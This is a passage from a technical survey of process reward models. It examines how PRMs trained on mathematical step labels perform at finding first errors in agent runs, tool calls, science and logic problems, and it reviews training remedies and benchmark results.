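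Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model as an agent. The reward gave equal weight to the final answer and to DataPRM's average step score. The trained model scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other data-analysis benchmarks, and did better than a model trained on final answers alone.

### Transfer from mathematics in ToolPRMBench

DataPRM's experiments measure how well a PRM chooses among finished runs, rather than how well it finds the first wrong step. *ToolPRMBench* tests PRMs on individual steps, including PRMs trained on mathematics. Each of its 984 cases gives the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The model must pick the correct action, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

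Li and colleagues built the cases from four collections of tool-using tasks. For some cases, they followed a reference solution up to a certain step and had a model propose a different action there. For others, they let an agent fail on its own, and a language model located the first wrong step and suggested a correction. GPT-5 and two other models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better, and people checked some of the disputed cases. In a sample of 100 verified cases, human judgement agreed with the models on 96.

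| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma-7b-prm | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
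| Claude-4.5-haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |

The mathematics PRMs average between 50.8% and 52.8%, about what guessing would give. If the PRMs scored both actions, an unsuitable decision threshold can't explain this, because only the order of the two scores would matter. Small general models without PRM training also do badly, with Qwen3-8B scoring 53.7% and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 44.8%. The results show that training on mathematical step labels didn't give these PRMs a useful skill for judging tool calls, but finding out whether it made them worse would require testing each PRM's own base model.

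The test itself also raises doubts. Li and colleagues don't explain how they used models built to output scores to choose between two actions. The entry listed as "Qwen2.5-Math-7B" may not be a PRM, because that is the name of a mathematics solver and the paper cites the report on that solver. The stronger Qwen PRMs that lead on ProcessBench are not listed under their own names.

GPT-5 picks the correct action in only 44.1% of the BFCL cases, which is especially odd because it was one of the three models that verified the labels. Many of these cases may have been disputed, or their labels may depend on rules like the one for the copy command. Without BFCL, the gap is wider, with GPT-5 averaging 84.5% and the two models that are clearly mathematics PRMs averaging 50.2% and 55.5%.

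### Benchmarks that test only general judges

The published results on the other benchmarks with labelled agent errors are for general models rather than mathematics PRMs. These results can show that agent errors are hard to find, but not how much accuracy a PRM loses outside mathematics.

*AgentProcessBench* contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, taken from web search, function calling and simulated customer service. Human annotators labelled each step +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. In one case, a customer-service agent accepted a user's claim without checking it with a tool, a mistake that has no real counterpart in a mathematics problem.

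Of 20 prompted judges, the best was Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with thinking, which labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but gave the right verdict on the first error in only 65.8% of the runs. Passing an error-free run also counts as a right verdict. The smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 37.5%. The paper gives no chance level, but labelling every step +1 would get about 58% of the step labels right, averaged over the four task collections, by a calculation from the published shares of correct steps. Five of the eleven open models scored below this baseline.

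The judges were especially poor at identifying neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite in general PRMs, which scored failed exploration too low. The two results may be compatible, because a neutral step may only be redundant, while a grounding error produces a visible error message.

WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues published with their model Web-Shepherd, covers actions on websites. At each step, a model ranks one correct action among four wrong ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct action comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. A random order would average

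$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 0.457$$

or 45.7 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini scored as low as 34.4, while GPT-4o reached 70.3 when it also received a checklist of the goals that lead to the finished task.

The Who&When dataset contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) labelled these failures in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. For each failure, the judge must name both the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random.

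TRAVERSE, the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues drew from their collection of runs, tests whether models can find the first mistake in a long trajectory. It contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps. Six leading general models identified the exact step in 7.2% to 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 22.7% to 32.3% of failed terminal runs. These runs average about 30 steps, so a random guess would be right only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in only 21.9% of the software runs, but its answer was within three steps of the labelled mistake in 48.7%.

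| Benchmark | Task | Mathematics PRMs | Prompted judges | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRMBench | pick the better of two actions | 50.8–52.8% | 43.4–75.1% | 50% |
| AgentProcessBench | name the first step labelled −1, if any | – | 37.5–65.8% | not published |
| WebRewardBench | rank one correct action among five | – | 34.4–70.3 | 45.7 |
| Who&When | name the decisive step | – | 14.2% (best method) | – |
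| TRAVERSE, software and terminal runs | name the first mistake | – | 7.2–32.3% | about 3% |

Mathematics PRMs might do better or worse than prompted judges on the last four. Prompted judges kept more of their accuracy than PRMs did in science and logic, but that gap may not hold here. The low scores on TRAVERSE also reflect length, since its runs are several times as long as most mathematical solutions. On TRAVERSE's bioinformatics runs, which average 10 steps, GPT-5.5 found the first mistake in 63.2% of the failures, though there were only 38.

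A random guess can be too weak a baseline for first-error localisation. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of records of AI agents doing scientific work, includes 116 runs with an error. The first error is at step 0 in 68.1% of them, so always answering "step 0" would score far better than random guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time. TRAVERSE avoids this problem because its first errors are spread over many positions.

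TRAVERSE has a similar problem, however, when judges only have to decide whether a run contains a mistake. Rahman and colleagues conclude that this is much easier than finding the mistake, because the judges reach an F1 (here the ordinary kind, based on precision and recall) of up to 88.2% on terminal runs. But 541 of the 721 terminal runs failed, so flagging every run would score 85.7%, only 2.5 points less. In software engineering, flagging every run would score 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 beats that, with 69.9%.

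### PRMs trained on agent steps

Training can make small models much better at judging actions, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other kinds of agents. Web-Shepherd, which has 8 billion parameters, scores between 87.9 and 97.8 on WebRewardBench, far above GPT-4o. On ToolPRMBench, which uses other kinds of tools, it scores 49.2%, no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues saw the same problem within their own benchmark. They trained Qwen3-4B on cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox to produce three versions of a judge called ToolPRM. Two versions learned by imitating correct verdicts, one of them with written reasoning. Both did worse than the original Qwen3-4B on GTA and ToolTalk, which were not used in training. The third version, which also went through reinforcement learning, averaged 79.0% on these two collections, compared with 64.9% for the original model. Its overall average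 of 78.6% is higher than GPT-5's, but only because of BFCL, and GPT-5 still does better on GTA and ToolTalk.

Rahman and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter judge, on 1,904 labelled runs. For runs with mistakes, the main part of the reward is the share of correct steps that Scout passes multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it flags, so a model that passes every step scores 0 on this part, as it would on ProcessBench's harmonic mean. They report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general judges. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the runs that Scout chose solved 90.2% of the tasks, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

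Scout's training included no bioinformatics, yet using it to make choices raised success on bioinformatics tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%. This is modest evidence that the skill carries over between agent domains. We can infer little about mathematics from it, because Scout started from a general reasoning model and was trained only on agent runs. A direct test would train the same base model once on PRM800K and once on agent steps, then compare how well each version finds first errors in the same trajectories.

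## Methods that reduce the loss

Most proposed remedies change the training data. Some projects add other subjects, some use labels that a program can check, and some change what the labels mean. Several projects tested their PRMs only on choosing among finished solutions, so it is often unclear whether a remedy also helps a PRM find the first wrong step.

### Training on more subjects

If PRMs do badly in law and biology because they were trained only on mathematics, training them on those subjects should help. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with MMLU-Pro, the collection of multiple-choice questions that also supplied the science problems in *LSR-Ben*. They took up to 500 questions from each of its 14 subjects, 5,750 in total. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, wrote 16 solutions to each question. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then marked the first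 bad step, if any, in each solution, and the researchers discarded everything after it. This left 84,098 usable solutions, 56% of them with an error.

The labelling model received the right answer and a definition of a bad step. The definition covers incorrect steps and also those that are hard to verify, off topic or likely to lead to a dead end, so it is stricter than the one in *ProcessBench*. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "all correct" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones, so about a quarter of the labels are probably wrong. When they removed both the right answer and the definition from the prompt, agreement on the "all correct" solutions fell to 7%. They removed the two together, so the definition alone might have been enough. If it isn't, the method works only for questions with a known answer. The labels are much cheaper than human ones.

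VersaPRM also learned from mathematics. Zeng and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRM800K and then continued with the new data. They tested the result by weighted majority voting, which gives each solution a weight equal to its lowest step score and picks the answer with the highest total weight. If solution *i* has the answer $a_i$ and the step scores $r_{i,t}$, the chosen answer is

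$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \min_t r_{i,t}$$

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with 16 solutions per question.

| Method of choosing | Mathematics | Other 13 subjects | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no PRM | 62.4 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 49.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 64.1 | 57.0 | 37.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 67.2 | 57.3 | 36.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama trained on PRM800K only | 65.4 | 57.7 | 36.9 | 49.9 |
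| VersaPRM | 68.9 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 50.7 |

In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues highlight law, where they report gains over majority voting of 7.9 points for VersaPRM and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In their detailed results, however, the Qwen model gained only 0.35 points, and 1.3 is the gain for Math-Shepherd. The Qwen model they tested is the older one trained on PRM800K, not the stronger release with a similar name.

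The fourth row is a better baseline than either, because it is the same PRM before the extra training. Over that baseline, VersaPRM gained 7.0 points in law, 2.6 across the other subjects as a whole and 3.5 in mathematics. The new data therefore did not hurt performance in mathematics, at least by this measure.

Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the format of MMLU-Pro questions. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM only on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The mixture worked better both in mathematics and elsewhere, so the variety of subjects seems to matter. The base model matters too, since a version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the Llama version. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

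However, this experiment doesn't test VersaPRM outside its training domain, because that domain now includes law. The test questions are new, but they come from the same collection and subjects as the training questions, and the same model wrote the solutions to both. The logic problems in LSR-Ben are a harder test because they come from other collections and require the PRM to find the first wrong step. VersaPRM beat both Qwen PRMs on LSR-Ben, though its fitted thresholds may account for some of its lead.

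### Judging each step against the previous one

No training set can cover every fact in every subject. *ContextPRM* (2025) therefore tries to teach a skill that should apply anywhere, which is to judge whether a step follows from the one before it. It uses the same solutions as VersaPRM and starts from the same kind of mathematics PRM, but changes both the input and the labels. An ordinary PRM reads the whole solution up to the current step. ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current step:

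$$r_t = f_\theta(x, s_{t-1}, s_t)$$

For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step.

To produce the new labels, GPT-4o-mini compared each step with the one before it. It placed the first error earlier in 57% of the solutions labelled flawed in VersaPRM's data, and it found an error in 25% of those labelled correct. Many of the old labels were probably wrong, so some of these changes must be improvements. But a stricter labelling model would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can't separate improvements from greater strictness.

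The labels don't measure only coherence either, because false facts and miscalculations still count as bad steps. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The answer is riboflavin, but the second step of the solution gives biotin. VersaPRM scores this step 0.98 and ContextPRM scores it 0.01. ContextPRM is clearly better at finding this error, but the error is a false fact. The step follows coherently from the first one, which only explains what beta-oxidation is.

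The next step concludes that biotin is essential, and ContextPRM scores it 1.00. That score makes sense for a model that checks only the link between two adjacent steps, and it does no harm if the rule stops at the first low score. But checking only adjacent steps would be a problem when distant steps contradict each other. If a solution sets *x* = 3 in step 1 and uses *x* = 5 in step 6, ContextPRM can't detect the conflict unless step 5 repeats the value. A related flaw in the training labels is that they mark every pair of steps after the first error as wrong, even when the two steps fit together and the earlier error isn't in the model's input.

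In weighted majority voting, ContextPRM gained 6.5 points over a plain majority vote in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. The new input alone improved on VersaPRM by 1.1 points in these subjects and the new labels alone by 0.8, but together they added 4.3. In mathematics, however, ContextPRM scored 2.2% lower than VersaPRM. It also takes a separate copy of the question as input for each step, whereas an ordinary PRM scores all the steps in one pass.

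*ContextPRM* also tests transfer to unfamiliar subjects, using models given the new training in only one subject. Averaged over the test subjects, the gain over majority voting was 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 after philosophy, 1.7 after physics and 1.2 after history. The psychology and philosophy models beat VersaPRM's gain of 2.7, although VersaPRM was trained on all 14 subjects. The paper attributes the differences to some subjects depending more on logic and others more on knowledge. However, it classifies health as logical and physics as knowledge-based, and this classification looks made to fit the results.

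All of these gains are in choosing answers. The paper gives no F1 for locating the first error, though it shows individual cases in which ContextPRM found an error that VersaPRM missed, and others in which ContextPRM flagged a step later than the true first error.

### Planning problems with computed labels

Pisano and Navigli measured how well process reward models find the first error in problems outside mathematics. They avoided unreliable labels by using planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order or carrying cars across a river on a ferry that holds one car. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes such problems exactly by specifying the possible states, the actions, the conditions for each action and the goal, so a program can compute whether an action is possible and whether it helps reach the goal.

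At each state, the program samples several random actions, scores each on a five-level scale using a planner that finds the shortest solution, and turns the actions into sentences. It then takes an action with the best score and repeats the process from the next state until it reaches the goal. The examples below are invented.

| Score | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible in the current state | loading a second car onto the ferry |
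| 0.25 | makes the goal unreachable | pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can move it |
| 0.5 | forces a return to an earlier state | sailing off without the waiting car |
| 0.75 | possible, but not part of any shortest plan | taking a loaded car to the wrong port first |
| 1 | part of a shortest plan | loading the waiting car |

The planning data contains 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 planning domains. Generating it required only ordinary processors and no language model, so more data would be cheap to produce. But the sentences follow templates and don't read like a solver's reasoning. Pisano and Navigli therefore mixed the planning data with an equal number of samples from PRM800K or Math-Shepherd. A PRM trained only on planning data did worse on most tests, especially in mathematics.

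The table shows F1 for first-error localisation on *MR-Ben*, calculated as in ProcessBench, before and after adding planning data. The last column shows the difference. The first model is an existing PRM that was trained further.

| PRM | Mathematics | Biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.5 → 56.1 | 28.2 → 31.8 | 27.3 → 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 47.5 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 19.9 → 20.1 |
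| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 13.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 25.8 → 43.2 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 21.2 → 24.8 |

After training on planning data, all four PRMs got better at finding first errors outside mathematics, by 3.6 to 13.8 points. This is the most direct evidence that a remedy works, because the planning data contain no science. But the scores remain low, and most PRMs improved in mathematics as well. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects narrowed for two PRMs, widened for one and hardly changed for the fourth. The planning data seem to have done more to improve the PRMs overall than to make them less dependent on subject.

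The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from planning in particular. In the last three rows, the PRM with planning data trained on twice as many samples as the one without, and the experiment did not test an equal amount of additional mathematics. The strongest PRM, which had already learned from a large set of mathematical solutions, gained the least outside mathematics and gained only about two points on LSR-Ben.

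Outside mathematics, the Llama PRM scored slightly lower than the comparable Qwen PRM before the additional training and higher after it. Like the VersaPRM results, this suggests that a general base model can benefit more from additional training than one specialised in mathematics. However, the Llama PRM was 9 points worse in mathematics.

On harder mathematics, planning data mostly didn't help. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench before and after.

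| PRM | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average, all four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 → 83.2 | 66.3 → 66.5 | 73.5 → 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 70.4 → 77.3 | 53.2 → 51.6 | 60.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 61.1 → 71.4 | 38.6 → 36.8 | 46.9 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 67.4 → 71.7 | 7.6 → 23.2 | 30.4 → 44.0 |

For both PRMs trained on PRM800K, the loss from easy to hard problems grew, from 17.2 to 25.7 points for the Qwen model and from 22.5 to 34.6 points for the Llama model. Only the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels improved much on Omni-MATH. Pisano and Navigli report an average relative improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but most of it comes from that PRM's 45% gain.

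Planning data also made the PRMs more likely to flag steps as wrong in hard problems. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 57.6% of the errors in Omni-MATH, up from 55.2%, but it also wrongly flagged a step in 21.2% of the error-free solutions, up from 17.0%, so F1 hardly changed.

Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning data teach a PRM to check whether the conditions for a step hold, which would be useful because PRMs are bad at spotting missing conditions. In 100 cases that they read themselves, the PRMs trained with planning data were better at detecting false assumptions and unjustified constraints. Their results on *PRMBench* don't clearly support the idea, though. Planning data raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 65.5 to 67.5, but its score on the group that includes missing conditions fell from 75.5 to 60.2. That group also contains the alternative correct solutions,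 so the PRM could have scored lower because it marked more of those as wrong.

The PRMs learned to judge planning itself. The F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 17.3 to 90.3 on a planning domain that Pisano and Navigli left out of the training. This domain had different rules but the same kind of template sentences, so transfer to it was much easier than transfer from planning to biology.

### Training on graded labels

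One of Pisano and Navigli's methods needs no new data. Zheng and colleagues had counted PRM800K's neutral steps as correct when they trained their PRM. Pisano and Navigli instead kept all three labels (good, neutral and bad) as numbers and used regression to train the PRM to predict them.

The newer PRM scored 27.6 on MR-Ben's non-mathematics subjects, compared with 21.4 for the older PRM. This gain is about as large as the one from adding planning data. F1 on Omni-MATH rose from 44.3 to 53.2.

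Much of this may come from the PRM flagging steps more readily. On Omni-MATH, error accuracy rose from 29.8% to 49.7%, while correct-solution accuracy fell from 86.1% to 57.3%. If neutral steps pull the scores down, a fixed threshold will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Changing the older PRM's threshold so that it flags more steps might have had a similar effect, but nobody has published that comparison. The older version could even be better for filtering solutions.

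### Labels from logic solvers and proof checkers

Other projects get exact labels from formal logic. In FoVer, which Kamoi and colleagues introduced in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), language models solve logic and theorem-proving tasks, and programs check each step. Z3, which tests whether logical statements can all be true together, labels the steps in the logic tasks, and Isabelle, a proof checker, labels those in the proofs. The resulting training set, FoVer-40K, needs neither human labels nor repeated rollouts. Kamoi and colleagues report that training on it improves PRMs on reasoning in ordinary language.

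*VeriBound* (2026) points out that no theory explains why what a PRM learns from formally checked steps should transfer to tasks that no program can check. Exact labels can also teach a PRM a different definition of an error, as the labels in *LeanPRM* do.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) use a logic solver to create errors as well as to check them. They start with a correct chain of logical steps and change one step in the middle. The solver confirms that the changed step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, then recomputes all the later steps as if the changed step were true. Finally, they translate both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background.

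In an invented example, the facts are that Ada is a member, members have a key, people with a key may enter the lab, and people without a key must ask the porter.

| Step | Correct chain | Altered chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ada is a member. | Ada is a member. |
| 1 | So she has a key. | So she has no key. |
| 2 | So she may enter the lab. | So she must ask the porter. |

Step 1 of the altered chain is certain to be the first error, because the solver has checked that nothing before it supports the claim. Step 2 is a sound deduction from a false premise, as in many real mistakes. GPT-4o's edits in PRMBench didn't guarantee which step was the first error. Zeng and colleagues also had a language model insert errors into correct solutions, but adding the 73,829 altered solutions to VersaPRM's training data didn't significantly improve it. These errors weren't formally checked, though that may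 not be why they didn't help.

Chi and Wang tested whether PRMs trained on these logic problems could find the first error in mathematics solutions. This reverses the usual direction of the shift. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench for models based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
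| 5,000 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

More data helped, although 5,000 examples slightly lowered the score on OlympiadBench. The average of 19.2 is still very low compared with the 46.9 that Pisano and Navigli's PRM, from the same Llama family, reached with PRM800K alone. Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. A base model that scores 4.1 may barely follow the task instructions, and examples from any subject would train it to look for a first error and report it in the right form. Training the same model on 20,000 logic problems with randomly placed labels would show how much of the gain comes from learning the task format.

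The data did help in choosing among eight solutions to logic problems. The average over seven logic benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with the Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. Chi and Wang did not report the trained PRMs' first-error accuracy on logic problems. They acknowledge that their templates cover only some of the errors solvers make, and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical structure. It would be hard to apply to law or medicine.

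### Reasoning before scoring

*ContextPRM* notes that generative PRMs such as ThinkPRM, GenPRM and R-PRM gain accuracy by using more computation at test time. GenPRM-7B kept its accuracy on harder mathematics, but R-PRM-7B didn't.

There is less evidence on whether written reasoning helps a PRM find first errors in science, because LSR-Ben did not include generative PRMs. The small Qwen3 judges gained little from thinking in biology, perhaps because they lacked the relevant facts, and a generative PRM built on a small model would probably have the same weakness.

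Retrieval could supply facts that a PRM lacks. Before scoring a claim about biotin, a PRM could look up the relevant page of a biochemistry textbook or find a similar question with a known solution. This should help most with knowledge errors and hardly at all with logic problems that already state every premise. File access helps in judging data-analysis agents, which is some indirect evidence that retrieval would help PRMs. Each lookup would add time and cost, and the PRM would have to identify which claims need checking.

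### Results without a domain shift

All the data-based remedies assume that a PRM would do well in a subject if it had enough training in it. An experiment by Jia and colleagues tests this assumption. They trained a Qwen3-4B-based PRM on VersaPRM's labelled solutions and tested it on other solutions from the same set, so the training and test subjects were the same.

The PRM was trained on 67,337 solutions with step labels and reached an F1 of only 49.45 on 8,360 others. Jia and colleagues split the set at random, and it has about 15 solutions per question, so the training data probably included other solutions to nearly every test question, which should have made the test easier.

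Unlike the mathematics PRMs in LSR-Ben, which miss most errors, this PRM locates 77.1% of the first errors but accepts only 36.4% of the flawless solutions. A threshold that flags fewer steps might raise its F1 considerably above 49.45 with the same training data. A larger base model with more knowledge would probably do better too.

Wrong labels also limit the score. If the hand check by Zeng and colleagues is representative, a perfect judge would match about 70% of the labels on flawed solutions and 83% of those on flawless ones, for an F1 of about 76. The PRM scores 77.1% on flawed solutions, above that 70%, so it may have learned the labelling model's mistakes, although the hand check covered only 60 flawed solutions, too few to be sure. Wrong labels can't explain why the PRM rejects nearly two thirds of the flawless solutions.

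Jia and colleagues also have a method that needs only one label per solution, marking whether it contains an error. With the same base model, this method scored 64.3 on ProcessBench after training on PRM800K, but 46.0 on the MMLU-Pro solutions after training on other solutions from that set. The second score is 18 points lower, even though that test involved no change of subject and ProcessBench includes Olympiad problems much harder than most of PRM800K. The tests also differ in label quality and in how they define a bad step, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difficulty of the subjects. But it suggests that training on the new subjects would not recover all the accuracy PRMs lose outside mathematics, at least with labels of this quality and a base model of this size.

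## Why tests of answer selection show less loss

PRMs look best outside their training domain when they choose among finished solutions. In several experiments, PRMs trained only on mathematics, or only on easy problems, picked correct answers on science exams, harder problems and programming tasks. These results are compatible with poor scores at finding the first error, because a PRM can rank solutions well without locating the errors in them.

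### Exams, harder problems and programs

Lightman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. Their PRM, built on GPT-4 and trained on PRM800K, chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover college-level material, and AMC mathematics competitions. The model had almost certainly not seen the questions, because the exams came out after the team compiled its training text.

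| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting on every exam, and the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. But only the chemistry and physics exams test a domain shift. On those two, the PRM answered 87 of 105 questions correctly and majority voting answered 80. Most of the PRM's overall gain over majority voting came from the AMC, whose problems resemble those in MATH. Lightman and colleagues claim only that the PRM tolerates a modest shift.

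A PRM can select a correct solution even when correct solutions are very rare. GPT-4 correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in only about one attempt in a thousand, yet the PRM ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860. Lightman and colleagues say they chose this example because the PRM succeeded.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested a shift in difficulty by training reward models only on the three easiest of MATH's five levels. These models then re-ranked a solver's attempts at harder problems, or rewarded the solver during reinforcement learning. This approach could beat both imitation and final-answer rewards, even when those methods used problems from all five levels. The hope is that people can check easy work reliably, and that a model trained on their judgements can then supervise work they can't check.

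PRMs released by the same project did badly at judging steps in *PRMBench*. One of them, Llemma-PRM800k-7B, flagged the first wrong step in only 22.2% of the flawed solutions.

In the most recent study, *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both starting from the general model Qwen2.5-72B. Each PRM then chose among programs written by three solvers. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over four code benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

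| Solver | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM beat the code PRM in eight of the twelve combinations of solver and benchmark, tied in two and lost in two. It also beat the majority vote in eleven of the twelve. Its largest gain over the vote came on LiveCodeBench with the smallest solver, where the share of solved tasks rose from 15.6% to 22.6%. With QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, the average gain was only about one point.

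The training data for the two PRMs differed in labelling as well as subject. The mathematics data combined PRM800K with Math-Shepherd and apparently kept only steps on which several language models agreed about the error. The code labels came from language-model annotation, with no mention of the same filter. The mathematics PRM may therefore have done better because its labels were cleaner. The base model was also already good at programming, so the code training may have added little. Prompting the base model to choose the programs would help to show how much either PRM gained from its training.

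Chen and colleagues also looked for a shared pattern in the solutions the PRMs chose. They measured how strongly each solution activated the weights of a reference model, and compared the results across subjects. The similarity between mathematics and code solutions was 26.75 without selection and 30.95 when the PRMs had chosen both. In one example, the PRM gave higher scores to steps that reconsidered earlier work. A preference for solutions that look careful would help with selection in any subject, but it wouldn't identify which step is wrong. The code experiments don't test whether either PRM can find wrong steps.

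### Ranking and localising

In best-of-N selection, the choice is right if the solution with the highest score has the right answer. To locate a first error at step *k* with threshold $\tau$, the PRM has to satisfy a stricter condition:

$$r_0,\dots,r_{k-1}\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad r_k<\tau$$

An invented example shows how much accuracy at selecting answers can differ from accuracy at finding wrong steps. A hall costs €40 an hour plus a fixed fee of €30, and the problem asks for the price of 3 hours and 30 minutes. The right answer is €170. The threshold for judging a step wrong is 0.5.

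| Solution | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Scores | First wrong step | PRM's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 h 30 min = 3.5 h | 3.5 × 40 = 140 | 140 + 30 = 170 | 0.96, 0.93, 0.91 | none | all correct |
| B | 3 h 30 min = 3.3 h | 3.3 × 40 = 132 | 132 + 30 = 162 | 0.81, 0.42, 0.60 | 0 | step 1 |
| C | 3 h 30 min = 3.5 h | 3.5 × 40 = 150 | 150 + 30 = 180 | 0.96, 0.66, 0.35 | 1 | step 2 |
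| D | 3 h cost 120 | half an hour costs 20 | total: 140 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.52 | 2 | step 1 |

Solution A scores highest by a wide margin, whether a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores. A majority vote wouldn't help, because all four answers differ. Yet the PRM puts the error in the wrong place in every flawed solution, so its error accuracy and F1 are both 0. Selection works here because each flawed solution has a low score at some step, regardless of which step it is.

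Selection also doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. If the PRM halved every score in the table, A would still have the highest minimum, but the PRM would flag step 0 in all four solutions. This is one reason harder problems can reduce accuracy less in selection than in finding the first error. If a PRM gives low scores to every step in an unfamiliar problem, the scores of all the candidates fall together. Jia and colleagues tested several PRMs on both tasks. For three of them, they had to choose a threshold on MATH before measuring first-error accuracy, whereas selection needed no threshold.

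*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly while its scores are arbitrarily far from the true values. A model's scores can also be close to the true values and still put pairs in the wrong order.

Selection is also much more forgiving of false alarms than of missed errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this for a simplified reward model that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are right, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the model accepts, and $\beta$ the share of right ones that it rejects. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of selection approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

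$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{(1-p)\,\alpha+p(1-\beta)}$$

Suppose that 40% of solutions are right and a model chooses from eight candidates. By the paper's full formula, a model that rejects half of the right solutions and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones picks a right solution 72% of the time. A model that rejects a tenth of the right solutions and accepts half of the wrong ones does so only 55% of the time. The harmonic mean of the accuracies on right and wrong solutions is 64% for both models, so a score like F1 would not distinguish them.

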